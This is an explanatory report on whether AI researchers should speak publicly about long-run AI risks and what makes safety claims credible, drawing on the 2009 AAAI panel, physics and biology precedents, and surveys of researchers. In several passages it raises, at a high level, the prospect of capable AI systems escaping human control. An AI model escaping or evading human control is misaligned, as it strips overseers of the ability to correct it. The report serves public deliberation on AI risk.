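# Should AI researchers speak publicly about long-run risks, and what makes their safety claims credible?

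## How the question arose among AI researchers

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have argued since at least 2009 over how to talk publicly about the dangers of their field. One question is whether a researcher who thinks the work could go badly wrong should say so outside the profession, where the statement may frighten people, invite restrictions on research or turn out to be mistaken. The other is how people who build AI systems can get anyone to believe them when they say a system is safe.

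In this report, a long-run risk is a possible large harm from AI systems more capable than today's, including loss of human control over them. A warning is a statement by someone with relevant knowledge that AI research may cause serious harm. A safety claim is a statement by a developer or researcher that a system, or the way its makers build it, is acceptably safe. Frontier developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models.

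Either question can arise without the other. A university scientist can warn about long-run risks without having built anything that needs a safety claim, and a company can vouch for one product without saying where the research is heading. In both cases, listeners have to decide how far to trust a technical expert on something they cannot check.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including the two chairs, Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, and Sebastian Thrun, known for the driverless car Stanley. The panel's terms of reference included responding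 to fears that people might lose control of intelligent machines and addressing "the myths and potential realities" of those fears.

The fears came largely from outside the profession. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a sufficiently clever machine could design a cleverer one, which could design a cleverer one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge later popularised the idea as the Singularity, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil promised that it would bring long life and wealth. In an interview for The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz compared the appeal of these ideas to that of the Rapture. He had felt that the profession would sooner or later have to make "some sort of statement or assessment", because the people voicing such hopes and worries were getting louder.

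The panel divided its work among three groups. David McAllester chaired the group on pace, concerns and control, which reviewed popular forecasts, earlier writing on an intelligence explosion, and attempts to devise behavioural rules for autonomous systems like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. David Waltz's group, on ethics and law, considered who is liable when an autonomous system does something damaging that nobody foresaw, and how people will respond to machines that display feelings they do not have. AAAI's page lists Milind Tambe's group as "Potentially Disruptive Advances", but the chairs' summary describes the remaining group's subject as shorter-term challenges. Its members discussed privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, smooth handovers of control between machine and person, and the chance that criminals or hostile governments would build malware able to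 learn about its victims.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the interim report that Horvitz and Selman issued in August 2009, recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity, and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group on pace and control therefore suggested public outreach to explain "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and why scientists were comfortable. It also suggested educating people about AI's promise and shifting attention to nearer, more tractable problems.

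The panel's members also felt that the field needed more research on how to understand and verify the range of behaviours of complex computational systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Verifying a system means establishing, ideally by proof, that its behaviour stays within stated bounds. Some members also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" properly and classify its possible forms, which they thought would improve understanding of how likely each one was.

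These recommendations are in tension, because the panel proposed to tell the public that an event was unlikely while some of its members thought the event still lacked a good definition. Experienced scientists can reasonably hold a low estimate without a formal model, and they can consistently ask for research on a danger they think improbable. But Horvitz and Selman's interim report gives no argument for the low estimate that an outside reader could examine, so the reader had to accept it on the standing of the people who gave it. The panel handled criminal misuse differently. The chairs knew of no actual case of that either, but they advised vigilance and defensive research "in advance of evidence" and did not suggest that anyone reassure the public.

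After several months of discussion by email and telephone, members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference ground on the Californian coast. The chairs said they chose it mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also chose it for its symbolism. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to consider the hazards of recombinant DNA, and Horvitz and Selman hoped to write something as crisp and easy for the public to digest as the biologists' report.

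The chairs said that their situation otherwise differed from the biologists'. The biologists had faced a sudden new ability to modify genetic material and had met during a moratorium on the research. AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and AI scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. The chairs did see applications spreading faster, people relying more on automation, and toolkits making advanced methods available to developers outside the research community. Some panelists thought the sense of urgency existed mainly among non-experts, who were hearing about a book and a forthcoming film called *The Singularity Is Near*.

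The public heard about the meeting before the interim report came out, through a New York Times story with a different emphasis. The story ran in late July under a headline about worried scientists and opened with researchers debating limits on work that might lead to loss of human control. It mentioned only several paragraphs later that the same researchers generally discounted the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences. Paul Berg, the organiser of the 1975 meeting, advised scientists in the story to engage the public before opposing sides become entrenched. Mitchell told the newspaper that he had gone to Asilomar thinking the predictions of the well-known prophets of superintelligence were far off. He came away wanting to be "more outspoken", in particular about the vast amounts of data that others collect on people's personal lives.

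The advice to reassure the public drew criticism within a year of the interim report. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher in Madison, Wisconsin, quoted the sentence about low likelihood in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (Hibbard, 2010). He grouped the panel with Kurzweil and the writer Jaron Lanier, who in his view were also soothing people who had reason to worry. Hibbard expected machines much more intelligent than humans within the lifetime of children already born. He partly agreed with the panel's central point, allowing that people might never lose control of the machines, but he feared what the machines' owners would do with them: mass unemployment, robot armies in the service of dictators, and a class system in which the rich buy greater intelligence and use it to become richer. His objection therefore holds even if the panel's estimate was right, because a true statement that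 one catastrophe is improbable can still leave the public less prepared for others. Hibbard asked for open debate based on neither film plots nor assurances that humans are in charge.

### How the mood changed

The chairs' case for calm relied on the field's slow pace, which had changed within about five years. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from around that time, Selman recalled that the general sentiment in 2009 had favored careful study without great urgency. Researchers had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, "too alarmist" and perhaps over-hyped. He wrote that sentiment had since shifted among "a good fraction of AI researchers" because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

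His main explanation was that machine perception had started to work. For more than fifty years, researchers had developed techniques for reasoning, search and planning, assuming that something else would "somehow" give the machine a description of its surroundings. Robots could not really see or hear, and even Thrun's Stanley, in 2005, drove around "blind", as Selman put it. Once perceptual systems produced usable output, researchers could apply many existing methods in the real world.

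The improvement in perception came from deep learning, the training of many-layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data. Selman dated its core ideas to the mid-1980s and said they had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He added that the field had not predicted the advance and that many researchers had abandoned neural networks. Meanwhile, companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu had brought engineering teams and commercial interest on a scale new to the field.

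That aside is stronger evidence against expert reassurance than anything Hibbard wrote. The panel's members knew the field as well as anyone, yet a development from within it surprised them. But the slides give one co-chair's impression, and he attached no number to his "good fraction". He also listed things machines could not yet do. A person who reads that a large ball crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam" knows at once that the table was made of Styrofoam, and Selman counted that sort of common sense among the important unknowns.

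More researchers saw human-level AI approaching, Selman wrote, but they had no consensus on what to do about it. He returned to the comparison with the biologists of 1975 and pointed out a difference. Their experiments had posed immediate risks to the researchers and the population, and physical containment did much to reduce those risks. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but they would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, which already existed and had other uses. Selman preferred to build safeguards into the systems themselves, through provable constraints on behaviour or separate modules that monitor a running system. His proposal was close to the verification research the panel had asked for in 2009, though he felt more urgency than the panel had.

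Other leaders of the field changed their advice about communication but hardly changed their estimate of the risk. Thomas Dietterich, president of AAAI in 2015 and a member of the 2009 panel, wrote *Rise of Concerns About AI* with Horvitz that October, after a year in which several famous people had called AI a threat to humanity. They still judged the risk of losing control "to be very small and far in the future", but now gave a reason, which the interim report had not done. They argued that a runaway chain of self-improvement contradicts computer scientists' understanding of how computational complexity limits learning and reasoning, since some problems require so much computation that cleverness alone will not solve them. They granted that no formal work had explored the possibility in depth, and that self-design might still produce significant jumps in competence. The panel had suggested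 educating people outside the field, but Dietterich and Horvitz asked for "an open, two-way channel" with the public that would cover concerns as well as opportunities.

In the same year, more than 11,000 people, including Horvitz, Selman and the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, signed the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). This open letter called for research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do", but it committed its signatories to little. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) relayed the blogger Scott Alexander's survey of prominent researchers' opinions. Alexander found that worried and sceptical experts held surprisingly similar views, as both groups wanted a few bright people to start working on the problem, without panic or a ban on research. He had chosen only researchers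 with strong statements on record, so his finding does not show what the rest of the field thought.

That common ground did not last. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that the prize-winning researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had joined Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman in signing a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The organisers deliberately kept it short. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote in a preamble that "it can be difficult to voice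 concerns" about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to open up discussion. By late 2026 heads of frontier developers were warning that their own systems could escape human control, and on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published calls for limits within hours of each other, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026).

### Alarmism, advertising and self-interest

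In 2009 the warnings came mostly from futurists and novelists, while experts offered reassurance. Listeners could dismiss the warnings as alarmism from people who did not build the systems. Someone who runs a company that builds them can't be dismissed that way, but may be suspected of a commercial motive. A company that calls its product dangerous is also advertising it as powerful, and strict rules may hurt its smaller competitors more than they hurt the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that informing the public about risks and advocating regulation gets his company accused of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the firms it is supposed to restrain. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made that charge against Amodei's proposals in November.

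Reassurance also invites suspicion. Researchers whose grants depend on public goodwill, and companies whose revenue does, have a motive to call their work safe whether or not it is. The members of the AAAI panel may have been entirely sincere, but they were vouching for the field in which they had made their careers. A frontier developer's chief executive has far more at stake, and often has to warn and reassure at the same time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the risks of AI as serious and then wrote that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". A listener who dismisses the warning as advertising and the reassurance as self-interest learns nothing from either, although few people are better placed than Amodei to judge the risks.

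## Arguments for and against researchers speaking in public about long-run risk

Some arguments about speaking publicly concern what researchers owe other people. Others concern what a warning would achieve, and in those arguments the two sides often share values but disagree about facts.

### What researchers owe the public

One argument for speaking publicly is that people have a right to know about dangers that others impose on them. Losing control of a very capable AI system would harm people who never used it or agreed to its development, so a researcher who believes this could happen should tell those people as well as colleagues. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018), a professional society for computer scientists, takes a similar view in its *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct*, which calls all people stakeholders in computing.

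The public can't have a claim to hear about every danger a scientist can imagine, so the argument for speaking needs a threshold. Huw Price and Matthew Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, propose that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a crude upper limit for AI that might threaten the species, they suggest the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights. It is unclear how a rate per flight applies to a technology that people develop once. Nobody can show that a new technology is that safe, so the rule alone would oblige researchers to publicise almost any danger they could not refute. They also need a positive reason to take the danger seriously, and Price and Connelly's reason is that many of the field's leading scientists do.

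This appeal to the scientists' concern assumes that they have evidence other people lack. That is also a reason for them to speak, because nobody else can warn of a danger that only insiders can see. Price and Connelly give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the seals for the booster rockets, had predicted "a catastrophe of the highest order" in a memo six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to launch safely. Their managers agreed at first, then overruled them when NASA officials objected.

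Price and Connelly concede that AI researchers are in a weaker position than Boisjoly's team, which had designed the system whose failure it predicted. Researchers who warn about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental abilities, are extrapolating to something not yet built. An employee who has watched an unreleased system misbehave is closer to Boisjoly's position than a professor who knows only published work. Boisjoly also made his case inside the organisation and lost, so his example supports public warnings only if a public warning would have worked better.

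Professional codes seem to give worried researchers a duty to speak. Under ACM's code, computing professionals have a duty "to report any signs of system risks that might result in harm", and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. They should also take extraordinary care with machine learning systems and help the public understand computing, including its limitations and vulnerabilities. IEEE, a professional society for engineers, similarly tells its members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", as Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) noted.

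The text of ACM's code supports less than that. Professionals must report major risks to "appropriate parties", who might be an employer or a regulator. They must keep trade secrets and research data confidential unless these are evidence of a breach of the law, an organisation's rules or the code, and even then they should disclose them only to appropriate authorities. ACM also warns that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful", and tells professionals to work only within their competence. Most of these rules are written for existing systems with identifiable faults, so they give little guidance on forecasts. The code is clearer about honesty, as it forbids deliberately misleading claims. A researcher would break it by publicly vouching for a system they privately think is dangerous, but not by declining an interview.

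Speaking early would also leave time to prepare. NASA had committees with the authority to weigh Boisjoly's advice, but Price and Connelly pointed out in 2023 that nothing comparable existed for AI, and creating such institutions takes years. Opponents may reply that rules written early may suit the wrong technology. One commenter on an internet post about speaking out had signed several open letters in favour of regulation, but thought a pause in AI development might do more good later. Researchers would then have firmer evidence of misbehaviour and could use the time better, the commenter argued. That is a reason to delay restrictions, but it does little to weaken the case for early discussion.

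### Soares's case for plain speaking

Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argued that many people who privately fear extinction talk in public about milder dangers that they expect to be more acceptable. He argued that listeners notice the stated worry does not fit the speaker's behaviour, and come away misinformed about the danger and suspicious of the speaker. He concluded that such people should say plainly what they believe.

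Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, by his account, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Soares had advised the drafters to name the threat of extinction and to write much tougher rules. A friend who helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder version might have become law. Soares points to politicians such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance, who said AI regulation would help China or established companies. He thinks they saw no sign that the bill was about survival, because people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. He admits that he and his friend both took the same events as support for what they already thought.

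Soares's other evidence comes from private conversations and from responses to his book. At a dinner with an elected official, the other guests would say only that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might wipe humanity out, and that the process could start within three years. Of about seven national security professionals whom Soares and Yudkowsky asked to endorse the book, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised it privately would do so publicly. The endorsements show that a blunt message can appeal to unexpected readers, but not that it would have persuaded a legislature, and Soares's friend remained unsure that it would have helped SB 1047.

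One commenter on Soares's advice thought it a mistake to present a belief as obvious to people who find it contentious, because they will wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots. Another agreed with his advice on how to share concerns but was not convinced that people should always share them. Soares replied that he was not asking anyone to pretend to be certain, and that courage, as he meant it, is compatible with politeness and with a milder view than his own. A guarded statement is therefore misleading only when the speaker's private view is stronger.

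### Speaking out from inside a frontier developer

Buteau and Bagiński (2025), in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, apply the demand for candour to people who work at frontier developers to make AI safer but privately prefer a ban on building AGI. They want these employees to state that preference publicly and to press their employers to allow such statements without retaliation. They also want the employees' friends and colleagues to praise those who speak and be "deeply skeptical" of the motives of those who don't. They argue that silence provides cover for people who join the companies for other reasons, and that it prevents common knowledge, where worried people know about one another's worry and can act on it.

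The proposal to judge people by whether they speak could defeat its purpose. In the comments on *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, one reader predicted that peer pressure to make extreme statements would be common under such a norm. Outsiders would then learn less from any one employee's alarm, because they could not tell whether the employee believed it or was giving in to pressure.

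Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, made the fullest case for quiet work in the same comments. Nanda argued that a ban was politically unlikely, and that a public call for one would either go unnoticed or irritate colleagues. Senior managers might come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them on decisions they could otherwise influence. So a researcher who wants to reduce the risk may do more good by staying on good terms with the company and arguing internally, for example in a widely shared memo. Nanda also asked readers to consider whether researchers simply disagreed before inferring that they were corrupt. Some of the other replies support this point. One OpenAI employee opposed a ban because it would deprive people of AI's benefits, while an Anthropic employee called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and reported no great social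 harm from saying so inside the company.

Soares replied that governments look to the companies' own researchers for signs of danger and are reassured when they see none. He argued that if everyone waits for a more receptive government, no government will become receptive. Nanda doubted that a few more people speaking out would matter when prize-winning scientists already had, and would have been shocked to see more than 50 employees, out of thousands, join in. Soares thought a dozen respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say.

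Soares and Nanda moved closer to agreement as they went on. Soares accepted that for a little-known researcher, earnest efforts inside the company were probably better than public statements. Nanda accepted that people who watch a company researcher's interviews may draw wrong conclusions, because anyone representing a large company in public is unlikely to speak entirely freely. Nanda's concession matters most for researchers who already give interviews, since their audience hears their optimism about safety work and may not hear that they would prefer the whole industry to slow down. The case for working inside the company is much stronger for researchers with no public profile, because their silence doesn't mislead anyone.

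A former OpenAI and DeepMind employee wrote in the thread that he had once shared Nanda's view but now thought patient insiders in Washington had achieved little before ChatGPT transformed the debate. Another commenter pointed out that ChatGPT had changed minds by showing what AI could do, which is little evidence that brave statements are effective.

### Doubts about forecasts and forecasters

Critics of public warnings often argue that long-range predictions have a poor record. They say a warning about AI far more capable than today's is a forecast, and because forecasts beyond a few years are unreliable, a scientist who issues one lends authority to a guess. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint about a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similar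 disaster. They argue that such questions treat researchers as having special knowledge of the future and hide how uncertain and divided researchers are.

Unreliable forecasting weakens reassurances just as much as warnings, because an expert who says disaster is unlikely is also making a forecast. A cautious person's choice then depends on which mistake is worse. Price and Connelly borrow an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with mild chest pain to avoid sending home a patient with a failing heart, while criminal courts accept some mistaken acquittals to avoid convicting the innocent. Price and Connelly think AI resembles the emergency room. The comparison is weaker than they suggest if a false alarm leads to long restrictions on a useful technology, but a warning does not itself impose restrictions. A researcher can meet the objection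 by stating the uncertainty along with the danger.

Another objection is that people who know how to build a system have no special knowledge of what it will do to society. Whether AI leads to unemployment or war depends on institutions that computer scientists don't study. The objection is sound for such questions, and ACM's rule about competence supports it. It is weaker against a warning that engineers don't know how to keep a system under control, because that is a technical claim.

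O'Donovan and colleagues add a sociological argument based on earlier research on technology. They expect the people closest to a technology to be less certain about it than people one step removed, and conclude that listeners should be sceptical of assessors with political or financial stakes. But closeness and stakes are separate. A doctoral student can work closely with a technology and have no stake in it, an investor can have a large stake and little direct contact, and a company founder may have both a large stake and close contact. Scepticism about people with stakes applies to a founder's promises of safety as much as to the founder's warnings, so it supports hearing from more people, especially researchers with less to gain.

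Many critics object that long-run risks are speculative and dramatic, and that warnings about them draw limited attention and political effort away from present harms such as bias, surveillance and fraud. In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In a reply, Price and Connelly called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They argued that the worries are connected. For example, if addictive algorithms are damaging mental health, societies will handle every other threat less well. They also thought that dismissing so large a danger required more expertise than *Nature*'s editors could have assembled behind closed doors.

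The last of these arguments is a good reason not to declare the topic closed. On crowding out, Price and Connelly show only that people can care about both. The critics' claim is about what audiences actually do, and experimenters have since tested it.

Warnings might also hasten the dangers they describe. Saying that a technology could overpower its makers implies that it will be powerful, which may give governments or companies a reason to get it first. A researcher who fears a race might therefore prefer to stay silent. One reply is that a warning adds little once rivals already know what the technology can do. Nuclear physicists had to choose between warning and silence in the 1930s, when most governments still knew nothing about the technology.

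### Leo Szilard and the secret of fission

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1933 that if a particle striking an atom released two more, it might start a chain reaction of enormous power. He patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in a few friendly countries. In 1935 he predicted that action would seem "premature" to many people until it was too late. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reports that leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They found secrecy in science alien, suspected that Szilard wanted money from his patent, and thought the chain reaction would not work, which was true of the methods he was then considering.

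The discovery in December 1938 that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them made the danger much more concrete. In New York, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi to keep new work on fission secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down a chain reaction he thought would probably never happen, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would. In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. According to his memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately. But he presented the letter as background to a cable he might send later, and when no cable came, the French assumed he had dropped the idea. In March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

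Szilard and his friends then came close to an agreement. Fermi reluctantly delayed his group's papers, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and two leading British physicists offered support. But Joliot's team refused in April. They believed in open science, feared losing credit and funding to rivals, and doubted that anyone could keep the results from Germany. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Fermi's university were promoting the plan. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi or another leading scientist had written to them. The team's next paper estimated how many neutrons each fission released, and physicists in Britain and Germany who read it alerted their governments.

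OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a United States government history, records that self-censorship largely collapsed at that point. In Weart's account, the secrecy began to work in 1940. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and his university persuaded him not to publish. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's absorption and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but they never obtained enough of it. By the summer, the physicist Gregory Breit had persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission for vetting. The scientists ran this scheme without government help.

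Katja Grace studied the episode for lessons about advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her view that the secrecy probably slowed the German project but may have mattered little, because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. She also found that the warning Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 led to a committee, but that the committee does not seem to have caused the American programme's later acceleration. In this case, a published measurement did more than the warning to start a race.

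Szilard is a poor precedent for silence about long-run AI risk. He wanted to hide results that would help someone build a bomb, but he warned colleagues and governments about the bomb throughout. A warning that future AI may escape control gives no instructions for causing harm, although a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard might. The agreement to withhold results also depended on a few laboratories and a common enemy, whereas AI companies compete with one another as well as with foreign rivals. Szilard's difficulty persuading people offers a more useful lesson. A hedged letter from a marginal figure failed, which gives some support to Soares's advice about plain wording and his hope that respected insiders will speak.

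### The recombinant DNA moratorium

The molecular biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 chose to discuss the risks of their work openly. They had learned to join genes from different species and feared that this might create diseases that could infect laboratory workers and then the public. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the debate, recounts that participants at a 1973 conference decided to make their concerns public. In July 1974, Paul Berg and others published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* calling for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. The Asilomar meeting the following February brought together about 150 people, including 16 journalists, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder*.

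Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments, despite widespread consternation. Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed to resume research under strict guidelines, which governments adopted and later relaxed as evidence accumulated. After twenty years and millions of experiments, nobody had documented a public health hazard from the technique. Berg and Singer argued that by being frank, researchers avoided restrictive national legislation and kept rules that could change with the evidence.

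The people involved were less content at the time. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine Distillations. By 1977, as Congress debated controls and activists demanded bans, Berg himself was telling a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". He later approved of it, after the legislation had failed and the feared diseases had not appeared. Critics who call the pause needless rely on the same good outcome. Judging a decision by its outcome rather than by what people knew when they made it is outcome bias. In 1974 the biologists had little data, and a short pause that they could lift was a defensible response.

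Other critics object to who made the decision. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that Luis Campos, a historian of science who led the organisation of a fiftieth-anniversary conference, described one view of the 1975 meeting, that it was elitist and exclusionary. A 2025 essay in *Science*, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, questions the "near-mythic" status of a meeting at which scientists took charge of governing themselves. The participants' own words give these critics some support. *Trust in Science* reproduces a passage in which Berg recalled that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Berg and Singer also confirm that the organisers deliberately left the ethics of genetic engineering off the agenda, partly for lack of time and partly because they thought the subject premature. The biologists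 were candid about the hazard but tried to keep control of the decision.

The precedent from molecular biology is encouraging for AI because scientists announced a danger before anyone had been hurt, and their field flourished. But molecular biology had little commercial revenue to lose in 1975, while frontier AI developers would be pausing their main business. Biologists could also learn about the hazard from contained experiments before relaxing the rules. Tests on today's AI systems may reveal little about much more capable ones, so it would be harder to know when to lift a moratorium. The case supports early public warnings more strongly than it supports the hope that researchers can agree to stop.

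### Premises that evidence can settle

No experiment will establish whether people have a right to hear about an uncertain danger, how to weigh a false alarm against a missed disaster, or how much loyalty an employee owes a company. Several other premises are factual:

- **Forecasts beyond a few years are unreliable.** Researchers can score old predictions about AI, including reassuring ones, against what happened.
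- **Insiders know more about the danger than outsiders.** If so, their predictions about new systems should be more accurate than those of outsiders who see only published work.
- **The people closest to a technology are the least certain about it.** Surveys can compare how confident builders, managers and investors are.
- **Guarded wording loses trust, and blunt wording persuades.** Experimenters can give randomly chosen readers different versions of the same warning. Testing the effect on legislators is harder.
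- **Policymakers take researchers' silence as reassurance.** Interviews could establish this, and Soares's evidence so far consists of private conversations.
- **Speaking publicly costs an employee influence.** The careers of people who have spoken offer some evidence, although those who expected the highest price probably kept quiet.
- **Long-run warnings displace concern about present harms.** Surveys can measure both kinds of concern before and after people read a warning.
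- **Warnings speed up rivals.** Historians can sometimes trace what prompted a government to act, as they did for fission, but they cannot rerun the events without the warning.

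## Why worried researchers often stay silent

Some AI researchers say nothing in public about long-run risk because they aren't very worried about it, while others keep quiet despite being worried. Surveys help separate the two groups, since respondents can usually answer without colleagues or employers finding out, but the results depend heavily on how the question is asked.

### What researchers say when asked

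A team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question about what worried them most about AI. As Karanam describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team sorted the answers by hand. Of 3,718 answers, 3.4% mentioned existential risk, which the team defined as fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. A similar share (4.0%) mentioned alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will act on human values and stay under human control. Respondents more often named malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Academics and industry researchers named existential risk about equally often.

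The figure of 3.4% slightly understates concern about long-run risk, because the team filed similar fears under other labels, including "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). The percentages for all the topics add up to about 137%, so some answers carried more than one label. At most about 10% of respondents raised a concern under the four labels closest to long-run risk, and the share is smaller if any answer carried more than one of those four.

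When an open question allows only one answer, respondents have to leave out their other worries. A researcher who is almost certain that AI will spread misinformation, and who thinks it has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity, can honestly answer "misinformation". AI Impacts, a research organisation, asks for the probability instead. In its 2023 survey, half of the 2,778 respondents put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Both results can be right, because UCL's 3.4% is a share of researchers, whereas AI Impacts' 5% is the probability that the middle respondent gave.

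Answers about probability also shift with the wording. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, recalls that in AI Impacts' 2022 survey the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or something as bad. The figure rose to 10% when the question was about humans losing control of advanced systems. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so consistent estimates would have gone down. Many respondents probably made up a number on the spot.

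Several researchers objected to AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited, but he declined after reading the questions. Some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will eventually exist, and Dietterich argued that almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation. She suspected that junior people and people keen to be heard were more likely to reply. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from effective altruist organisations that campaign on existential risk.

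Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that there should be at least one survey showing whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. After earlier complaints about low numbers, her team had invited more people from more conferences. She also said she had written up the case against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct.

Dietterich's criticism is a strong objection to reading the 5% as a forecast, since few respondents can have done a careful risk analysis. It matters less if the survey is read as a record of what researchers believe. Mitchell's point about who replies is more serious for that reading, because only about 14% of those invited responded, although nobody has shown which way this biases the result.

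Together, the surveys suggest that most researchers keep quiet about extinction partly because it isn't their main concern. They also suggest that many researchers think extinction is unlikely but possible. Their message is hard to deliver because they would be warning of an enormous danger that probably won't happen.

### Fear of being wrong in public

Across ten studies with 5,342 participants, *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely, large-scale risks because they fear others will think them alarmist and blame them for wasted resources if the harm doesn't happen.

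In the first study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts on biological risk who believed there was a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. The virus would kill millions, but they could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Half the participants were told that a warning would carry their name, and half that it would be anonymous. Both groups were told that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. Willingness to warn averaged 4.56 on a 7-point scale when the warning was public and 5.25 when it was anonymous. Concern about blame was 4.12 when the warning was public and 2.90 when it was anonymous.

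The vaccine is a good investment on these terms. Even if the virus killed only one million people, a 5% chance of preventing that is worth 50,000 lives on average, at a cost of $200,000 each. But giving the warning can still hurt the warner's reputation. Suppose the harm has probability p, and the warner gains g in reputation if right and loses c if wrong. The expected effect on the warner's reputation is pg − (1 − p)c. At p = 0.05, this is positive only if the gain is more than 19 times the loss. At p = 0.99, almost any gain is enough. The warner's prospects are even worse when the harm is extinction, because nobody would survive to credit a correct warning.

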